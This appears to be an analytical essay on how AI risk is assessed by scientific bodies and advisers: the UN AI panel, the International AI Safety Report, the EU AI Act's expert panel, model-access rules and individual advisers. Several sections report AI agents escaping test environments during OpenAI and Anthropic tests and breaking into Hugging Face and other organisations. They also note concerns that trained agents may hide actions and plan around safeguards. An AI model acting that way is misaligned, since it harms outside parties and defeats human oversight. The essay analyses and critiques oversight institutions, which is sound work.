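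Five of the panel's 40 members had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Besides Bengio, they are Hoda Heidari, one of its writers in 2025; Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee; and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the earlier report. Some overlap is inevitable if both bodies want leading researchers. But when the two reports agree, a government should not treat them as the views of two independent groups of scientists.

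Governments left the working methods of the UN's AI panel largely open. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that member states adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports. According to the article, the resolution on the AI panel included no process for defining such rules. This protects the panel from governments that might want to edit its findings, but it also leaves outsiders with no agreed standard for judging the panel's conduct.

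### A first report in four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and launched what it called a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, consultations, engagement with the scientific community and briefs on fast-moving issues would follow, and the next annual report would inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel therefore left much of the outside consultation until after publication, the reverse of the IPCC's order.

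The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers many more topics than the 2026 safety report, including agriculture, education, human rights, culture and child safety. Many of its findings rest on ordinary evidence. For example, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China.

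Its statements about control are more general. The members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. They warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the United Nations press release for the launch, Bengio said similarly that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Such statements are true but weak, as was the British annex's statement on existential risk in 2023, because science can offer few guarantees about any new technology. A minister would still want to know whether the members thought a catastrophe likely, and the summary does not give their estimates.

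The preface describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The next sentence calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". The General Assembly had asked the panel to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. The executive summary reports many points of consensus but no disagreement, even on loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues had reported a deep division among experts five months earlier. Perhaps the 40 members agreed more than the wider field. If so, that would have been worth reporting, along with how the panel had established it.

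*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues, among other things, that forty experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that the UN report smoothed this over. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They wanted the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views, and records of its deliberations. The criticism is fair, because a reader of the UN report cannot tell whether "broad consensus" means 39 members out of 40 or 25. The safety report at least has a written rule for a nominee who objects.

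### The Hugging Face breach

The panel's first brief concerned an incident in which AI agents reached the internet during an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that was not part of the test. People eventually stopped the breach. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates it to between May and July 2026.

The panel published what it called an advance unedited version of its assessment on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations of the event. Under the more mundane "default interpretation", basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious concern is how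 companies train agents. Training can give an agent goals that nobody intended, and the agent may then break safety rules that it understands and hide what it is doing. If so, better security might not be enough, because future agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them.

Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it, and operated somewhere that let it do so. He said all three conditions had now been met "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February safety report had used almost the same three conditions, so the brief applied an existing framework to a new case. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that models showed such behaviour mostly in laboratory settings and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. By September, the agents in the new case had harmed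 an outside company.

The panel separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. It concluded that stopping this breach did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, especially as the agents improved. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. One member, Qinghua Lu, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, though she doubted these methods would be enough without adaptation.

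Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The brief defines the term broadly, as any case where people can't reliably steer or halt an autonomous system. Agents that break into another company's computers during a test arguably meet that standard for as long as the episode lasts. The February report reserved the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which was not true of this breach. A government that read both documents would be more accurate to conclude that a small, recoverable loss of control had happened than that the speculative risk had, since there is still no record of a lasting, large-scale one. One breach also can't establish how often such incidents occur, though it does show that they can occur outside a laboratory.

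In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had picked this incident for its first brief, and argued that it had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, the brief stressed abstract risks of losing control and neglected legal liability, a well-tested way to make companies more careful. Salvaggio (2026) had made a related objection to the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, although he approved of one line in the report that traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

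The panel's release partly answers this, since its first explanation is that somebody neglected basic security. The two explanations are also compatible, just as a guard dog that bites a visitor may be both badly trained and badly fenced in, and its owner may be liable either way. The critics have a stronger argument about remedies. Governments already know how to hold a company responsible for damage to another company's computers, but nobody yet knows how to train an agent that will reliably never try to cause such damage.

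### Donors and conflicts of interest

The UN panel has depended on donors from the start. The resolution required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support it "within existing resources". In an exchange published by the United Nations, a reporter reminded Guterres that there were no resources, and he replied that he was sure there were many ways to find the money. By July the panel had named four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

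In their July article, Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of this funding or published individual members' declarations of interest. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues favoured full publication and rules on when a member must step aside. The article's publisher disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

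The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose products it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The UN's general position is that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, that they serve as individuals, and that neither the secretariat nor anyone else at the UN directs or approves their findings. This independence protects members against pressure from the UN itself. The disclosure rule is a weaker answer to a complaint about private donors, because the UN's description of it does not say whether disclosures are published or who would act on a conflict.

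A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a salary from the company, and it doesn't show which way a member would lean. Anyone who suspected the panel of favouring OpenAI would have to explain why it had just published a brief on a security failure during an OpenAI test. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson would reply that a brief about misaligned agents is less damaging to OpenAI than one about negligence. Readers could settle some of this if they had the declarations.

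The safety report has had a smaller dispute of the same kind, over Bengio's various roles. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) asked who checks how these roles interact, and pointed to a £720,000 contract that the British government planned to award to Mila without competition. The government's first stated reason was Bengio's position as chair of the report.

### Scope, balance and speed

Both bodies attract complaints about scope. The safety report now leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which many of the British paper's critics considered more urgent than loss of control. Its writers can answer that the UN panel covers these subjects. But Tucker and colleagues found that the panel also emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and treated the harms of existing systems thinly. They thought this reflected the research interests of its best-known members. The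 panel's executive summary only partly supports them, because it discusses sexual abuse imagery, damage to users' mental health and online manipulation before catastrophe, and addresses inequality between countries throughout. They are right that the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects.

Neither body offers much on military AI. The UN panel's mandate excludes the subject, which is awkward because the panel's own brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

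The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed two separate efforts, a broad UN process that deeply involved governments and reported every few years, and a yearly report by another body on only the risks of advanced AI. It warned that a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win political legitimacy. Two bodies now exist, but scientists lead the UN's, and it reports every year. Its content on risk does not look diluted so far, and the critics think there is, if anything, too much of it. It is harder to judge, after only one report, whether governments will accept the findings as legitimate without having approved them.

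Balance is a particular concern for the safety report because a single chair, well known for his fears about AI, decides the final wording. The list of contributors is a reasonable answer to this concern because it includes people on both sides of the argument. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic who had also reviewed the British paper, and Geoffrey Hinton, who is on the other side. Narayanan's Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. Their names do not prove that they were satisfied with the report, and the disclaimer is there partly so that they can contribute even if they are not.

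Tucker and colleagues also objected to the UN panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own products, yet its claims about capabilities rely heavily on figures from those companies and groups close to them. The panel had few obvious alternatives, and it acknowledges that institutions for independent assessment remain "embryonic", but it could have marked which figures came from developers. The same critics thought the panel had undervalued existing laws such as the EU's AI Act. The panel says that dozens of such instruments exist but that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

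Both bodies have worked quickly by the standards of international science. The UN panel assessed the Hugging Face breach within about two months of its end, while an IPCC report takes years. But each gain in speed has meant dropping a check. The panel wrote its July report before most of its outside consultation and released its September brief unedited. The safety report's main editions go through thorough review but quickly become outdated. The February 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and stated that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods, a judgement that was already doubtful by the summer.

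## The European Union's scientific panel and what experts are allowed to see

The European Union's scientific panel can issue warnings that officials must consider, whereas a government can ignore the International AI Safety Report or a brief from the UN panel without replying. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, if a majority of the panel's 60 members vote to send a qualified alert about an AI model, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to act. The Act also lets the panel ask the European Commission to demand documents from an AI company. The panel cannot fine a company or take a model off the market.

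### From suspicion to a qualified alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. These are models so capable that their harms could spread widely through society. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

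The panel has to give reasons for its suspicion but does not have to estimate the probability of harm, so it can issue alerts about speculative risks. Evidence that a particular model had repeatedly hidden its actions from testers would probably justify an alert, even if nobody could say how likely that model was to cause a disaster. A general fear that future AI will escape human control probably would not, because it is not about any particular model.

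The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 people on a panel of 60. If the panel needed consensus, a few sceptics could block a warning or weaken its wording. However, neither the Act nor the regulation requires an alert to include the vote count or the minority's reasons, so an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could look the same as a unanimous one.

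The panel could fix this in its rules of procedure. Those rules may also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. That is a sensible way to approve minutes, but an alert passed this way would be poor evidence of expert opinion, because members may simply not have replied.

The alert must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members may add information they have gathered themselves. They send the alert through a secure interface, where they can also correct or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

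The office then either closes the alert or uses one of the Commission's powers over AI companies. The Commission can request information or have experts evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, it can also request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the office acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then appoints three members to advise on the measures.

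The panel needs only a reason for suspicion to issue an alert, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This is a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence now and waiting for evidence that may come too late. A mistaken alert creates some paperwork for a company, so experts can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. Oddly, Article 93 does not set the same condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though the Commission would presumably want at least as much evidence for it.

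An alert does not oblige the office to investigate. Recital 163, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 only gives the Commission the option. If the office closes an alert, the regulation does not require it to tell the panel why. This omission is strange because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents. A US agency that rejects its reviewers' advice on a highly influential assessment must explain why in writing, and the office should do at least as much when it closes an alert from a panel of 31 scientists.

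### Asking for a company's documents

A request for information needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20 people. The rapporteur, the member who leads the task, sends it to the AI Office and must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs. The office has two weeks to decide and must take the company's trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission may issue the request under Article 91. The company must then answer, and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

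Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may then read the documents. They must first describe how they will keep the material secure, and they have access for a limited time. An alert needs the votes of 31 members. If the documents led to one, at least 28 of those members would be relying on three colleagues who had read them, so the vote would reflect far fewer than 31 independent judgements.

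The Commission also appoints the rapporteurs. Members may start work on an alert at any time, but only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents, so a group that suspects a problem may need the Commission's cooperation to get the evidence. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they apparently prepare their own alerts without pay.

### Who sits on the panel

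The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed in September 2025, but the Commission took more than eight months to announce the members. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor AI models in the year before August 2026, when the Commission's full powers began. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, so it could not issue alerts.

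Members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and the Commission can renew their terms. It must choose them for their expertise, which can be in computer science, fundamental rights or the effects of AI. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply, and nationals of these countries must make up at least four fifths of the panel. Eleven of the 60 members come from elsewhere, including two each from the United States, Canada and Britain, and one from China. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. One of the two Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also leads both of the international reports.

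During their term, members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This is much stricter than the practice of the UN panel, which includes company employees. The ban does not cover earlier jobs, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The ban does not mention shares either, but members must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises their judgement, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations alongside the members' biographies, which the UN panel had not done when its critics complained in July.

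The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, formally appoints the chair and assigns most of the work. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Article 68 of the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and there is no sign that the Commission has given any. Still, if the panel wanted to criticise the AI Office, it would rely on that office for administrative support.

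### The first six months

The panel's first real test came from two incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests went to developers of the most advanced models worldwide and covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

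On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed the recent incidents, how well people can still monitor AI models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

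The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Panel members may have suggested this question, since they had discussed the subject on 9 October, but the Commission has not said which questions came from them. Even so, outsiders know more about the panel's contribution than about the eight reviewers' work on the British paper of 2023.

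The question about every breach was a good one, whoever proposed it. A regulator that asks only about a famous incident learns nothing about the others. A complete list would give it a first count of how often models get out of their test environments and start a track record of small, recoverable failures of control.

On 23 November, nearly six months after its appointment, the panel met in person for the first time. Members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission also invited them to propose subjects.

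The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November mention no qualified alert, but the panel could have issued one without the public knowing. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it does not mention alerts by name, and it makes exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests". An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have added little by then, because the AI Office was already questioning both companies.

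The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December either. It was preparing them and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

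The Act's exemption for research may weaken the panel's alerts. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the law applies to tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the alerts will have the least force before a model's release, when outsiders know the least about it.

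### What a reviewer would need to see

Reviewers of a text see the draft and the sources it cites. This works well when the research is public, but much of the important evidence about frontier AI is held by companies. Suppose a draft states that a model failed to escape from a test environment in 50 attempts, and cites the developer's own report. A reviewer can check that the number matches the report. To judge the test, the reviewer would also need to know what tools the model had, how hard the testers pushed it, whether it detected that it was being tested, and whether the developer ran other tests it didn't report. Government experts can examine more than reviewers can, but they mostly see the models and test data that developers choose to share.

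Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can now evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

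The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a separate call for candidates. It must first consider, among other things, any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company may object to an evaluator, but the Commission can end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person does not qualify. A panel member could therefore examine a company's model directly instead of relying on the company's description of it. By early December, however, the Commission had not gone beyond written questions in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

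The AI Office may also be short of people. Before the new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They were right to ask for this, because the legal power already exists and the EU now needs people to use it.

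### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

The United States has a voluntary framework. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order from June called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies that saw this may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary request.

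The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which experts examine the models, what they test, or whether any scientist outside the government checks the results. American officials may well have seen more of the newest models than the Commission has. The EU's arrangement is much easier to criticise, partly because the Commission has published the rules.

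House Science Committee Republicans have published a bill that would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Congress could at least question the center's head about its work, whatever powers it had.

Britain's AI Security Institute also needs companies' consent to test their models. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the MPs wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused access in breach of an agreement at the Bletchley summit.

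Two years later, access still concerned another cross-party committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the need for independent verification of safety claims. The committee was sensible to separate these two, because officials might have full access to a model but let its developer design the tests, or an independent auditor might see only what the developer hands over. In either case the company would control much of the result.

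The other gaps the committee identified include mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity, and controls on training and on how companies use models internally. EU law already covers some of this on paper, but the research exemption makes it unclear how far the law applies inside companies.

The MPs had some trouble getting access themselves. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained in a letter to the institute's director on 7 September that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and then questioned the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee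 opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees may know what a company's documents leave out, though a hearing is no substitute for technical access. The November report lists whistleblower protection as another gap.

### How much secrecy is justified

Some secrecy protects the public. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each person with access is a possible target for thieves. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone who intends harm. Companies might answer less candidly if their rivals could read the replies, and publicity about an unproven suspicion could damage a company before it had a chance to respond.

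Regulators also have good reason to keep some information secret. If developers knew exactly what an evaluator planned to test, they could train a model to pass. This is presumably one reason the Commission can have a company switch off its logging.

These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but not to hide a whole review. Scientists cannot find mistakes in evidence they are not allowed to see, and the public cannot tell a careful investigation from a neglected one. Secrecy can also spare officials embarrassment. If the AI Office closed an alert that later turned out to be correct, outsiders might never learn that the panel had sent it. The exception for the EU's strategic interests is especially broad, because a government eager to attract AI companies could call almost anything strategic.

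The AI Office could publish the date of each alert, the number of votes for it and the office's decision, while withholding the technical evidence. It could also borrow from the Commission's rules for cases that may end in a fine. In these cases, a company may name outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read unredacted versions of all documents in the Commission's file except internal papers. They may not share the documents with the company. If the Commission can trust a company's advisers with other firms' secrets on those terms, it could let more than three members of its own panel read the evidence before they vote.

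## Individual scientists as advisers to governments

The UN panel took about two months to assess the Hugging Face breach, and the AI Office may take two weeks just to decide whether the EU's panel can have a company's documents. A scientist who advises a minister in person can give a first opinion the same afternoon. That opinion may well be wrong, but a minister who has to answer questions in parliament that evening can't wait for a careful brief.

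A private adviser can also be blunter. An adviser who thinks a company's safety tests are worthless can tell the minister directly, whereas a panel member needs the other members to agree before the report can include that judgement.

Advisers can also interpret a report. For example, Bengio and colleagues gave loss of control an "uncertain likelihood". An adviser could explain the disagreement behind that phrase and say which side has the better arguments. The adviser could then recommend a policy, which the international bodies may not do in their reports.

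It is less clear how much influence one scientist has. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, a small group of scientists once had real influence on the US government, but the individual's voice is now "lost in the din" of a larger and more disorderly policy process. AI may be a partial exception, because governments have few AI specialists of their own and often turn to the same well-known people.

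### Pielke's four roles

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), and people who write about scientific advice still use them.

| Role | What the scientist does | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and stays out of policy | Shows that a model can switch off a simulated oversight mechanism, and leaves others to decide what to do about it |
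| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Tells a minister whether any current model can copy itself to another computer |
| Issue advocate | Argues for a particular policy | Calls for a treaty to limit the training of the most capable models |
| Honest broker | Sets out the possible policies and their likely consequences | Compares a treaty, licensing, compulsory incident reports and doing nothing |

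Pielke derived his four roles for scientists from two questions. The first is about democracy. As American Scientist explains, he contrasts a view he names after James Madison, in which scientists lend their knowledge to one interest group or another, with a view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, in which experts clarify the choices for everyone else. The second question is whether scientists should only supply facts or also get involved in how people use them. On the Madison view, a scientist who only supplies facts is a pure scientist, and one who gets involved is an issue advocate. On the Schattschneider view, the first is a science arbiter and the second is an honest broker.

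The honest broker and the issue advocate are easy to confuse because both take part in the decision. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as someone who has no stake in the outcome and tries to widen or clarify the choice. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, ideally to one option.

The suitable role depends on the problem. Pielke's book contrasts people who see a tornado coming with people debating abortion. The first group all want to survive, so a meteorologist who knows where the tornado is heading can largely settle what they should do. No scientific finding would settle the second group's dispute, because its members want different things. The risk of losing control of AI partly resembles the second case. Everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely it is and how much progress they would give up to make it less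 likely, and a science arbiter can resolve only part of that disagreement.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke thinks that one person can hardly serve as an honest broker or an arbiter, especially on a highly political subject. There are often many views of what the science shows, every scientist has biases, and nobody knows everything relevant. If he is right, individual advisers are worst at being honest brokers, which is the role most needed when a risk is speculative. A minister could partly make up for this by consulting two advisers who disagree.

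### Why the roles are hard to keep apart

Pielke worries most about what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists claim to be reporting facts while promoting a policy. He thinks that people who describe themselves as science communicators, without considering which role they are playing, are especially likely to do this. He has also accused the IPCC of it.

Critics reply that even a candid honest broker has to decide which options to present and which consequences to mention. A broker who lists four ways to regulate AI companies and leaves out nationalising them has narrowed the choice. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from 4S, an academic society that studies science and technology, contrasts the honest broker with the "thoughtful partisan" proposed by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Thoughtful partisans admit that their analysis serves some interests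 and values more than others, and try to help people solve a problem together.

The UN panel's first report recommends no policies, which Mila says was meant to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. But in the UN press release for the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on what one would give up to reduce it, so Ressa was making a value judgement. She was entitled to make it, but journalists would naturally report it as a finding of the panel.

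Critics are probably right that no adviser can completely separate reporting evidence from recommending action. The distinction is still useful because a minister can ask whether a statement describes the evidence or what the adviser wants done, and a good adviser should be able to answer for most statements.

### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has advised the Canadian government since 2019 and has taken on many other posts since 2023.

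| Date | Post | What it lets him do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reviewer of the British paper on frontier AI | Comment on a draft |
| November 2023 | Chair of the international safety report | Choose the writers and settle the wording |
| September 2024 | Chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Lead the drafting of safety measures for AI companies |
| July 2025 | Adviser to the Alignment Project, a British research fund | Guide the direction of the research |
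| March 2026 | Co-chair of the UN panel | Lead its yearly reports and shorter briefs |
| June 2026 | Member of the EU's scientific panel | Cast one of 60 votes on a qualified alert |
| October 2026 | Member of Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence | Advise the government on its AI strategy |

Bengio's Canadian post requires him to recommend policies, which he may not do in the two international reports. Nichols (2026) reports in *Federal government launches new national AI council* that Canada's council has 13 members, including investors and a senator, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney wants their advice on managing AI's risks and seizing its opportunities.

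Bengio also campaigns. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that the technology needed guardrails similar to those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Five days later the UN panel he co-chairs published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, which concluded that the main risk factors for loss of control had come together. The brief was carefully reasoned, and the panel has 39 other members. But a reader who knew about the interview might wonder whether Bengio's view had influenced the brief or was itself based on the same evidence, and the panel has published no record that would show which.

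Bengio's clearest effect on a rule is in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. He chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risks. The final version, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess loss of control along with three other risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. He was one of several chairs, hundreds of organisations commented, and the Act's preamble already mentioned problems of human control, so he isn't solely responsible for the requirement. Still, his influence on the code is much easier to trace than any he had on the British paper of 2023.

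Governments also pay for some of Bengio's research. LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times. He advises the Canadian government, and Germany also helps fund the UN panel. The Alignment Project has awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months, according to Kahl, citing a minister's answer in the House of Lords. The minister said that the project's advisory board, which includes Bengio, played no part in choosing grants, but did not say what interests its members had declared or whether any had stepped aside.

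Kahl calls these questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. That seems fair, because none of the money was secret and the grant went to LawZero, not to him. Because the board was separate from grant decisions, the most obvious conflict doesn't arise. It is still unclear whether the board helped set the priorities under which LawZero later applied, which the British government could clarify in a short statement.

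### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano reviewed the British paper as head of the Alignment Research Center. Six months later, in April 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, and contribute guidance on such tests, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. The job let him decide how to test models, rather than only question whether a test was good enough, as a reviewer does.

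NIST staff and scientists threatened to resign over his expected appointment, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which relied on at least two anonymous sources. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, described the opposition as rumours. Nobody seems to have established how many people objected or whether anyone left.

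Ars Technica also reported that Christiano was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom", and that some critics feared his appointment would encourage unscientific speculation. Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way soon after building powerful AI at 46%. The second estimate covers much more than a takeover, and he had described both as rough personal estimates.

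The critics reasonably questioned the estimates, which no laboratory could check, but this was a weak objection to him doing this job. Other people can repeat a test of whether a model helps to plan a cyberattack, whatever the tester believes about the distant future. His beliefs would have more influence on which tests the institute chose, but colleagues with other priorities could have balanced that.

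Christiano's effect on policy is hard to trace. The institute published draft guidance on managing the risks of misuse while he was there, but NIST does not attribute any part of it to him. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and he stayed on, later as a senior technical adviser. He served under two administrations with very different AI policies, so officials in both apparently found him useful.

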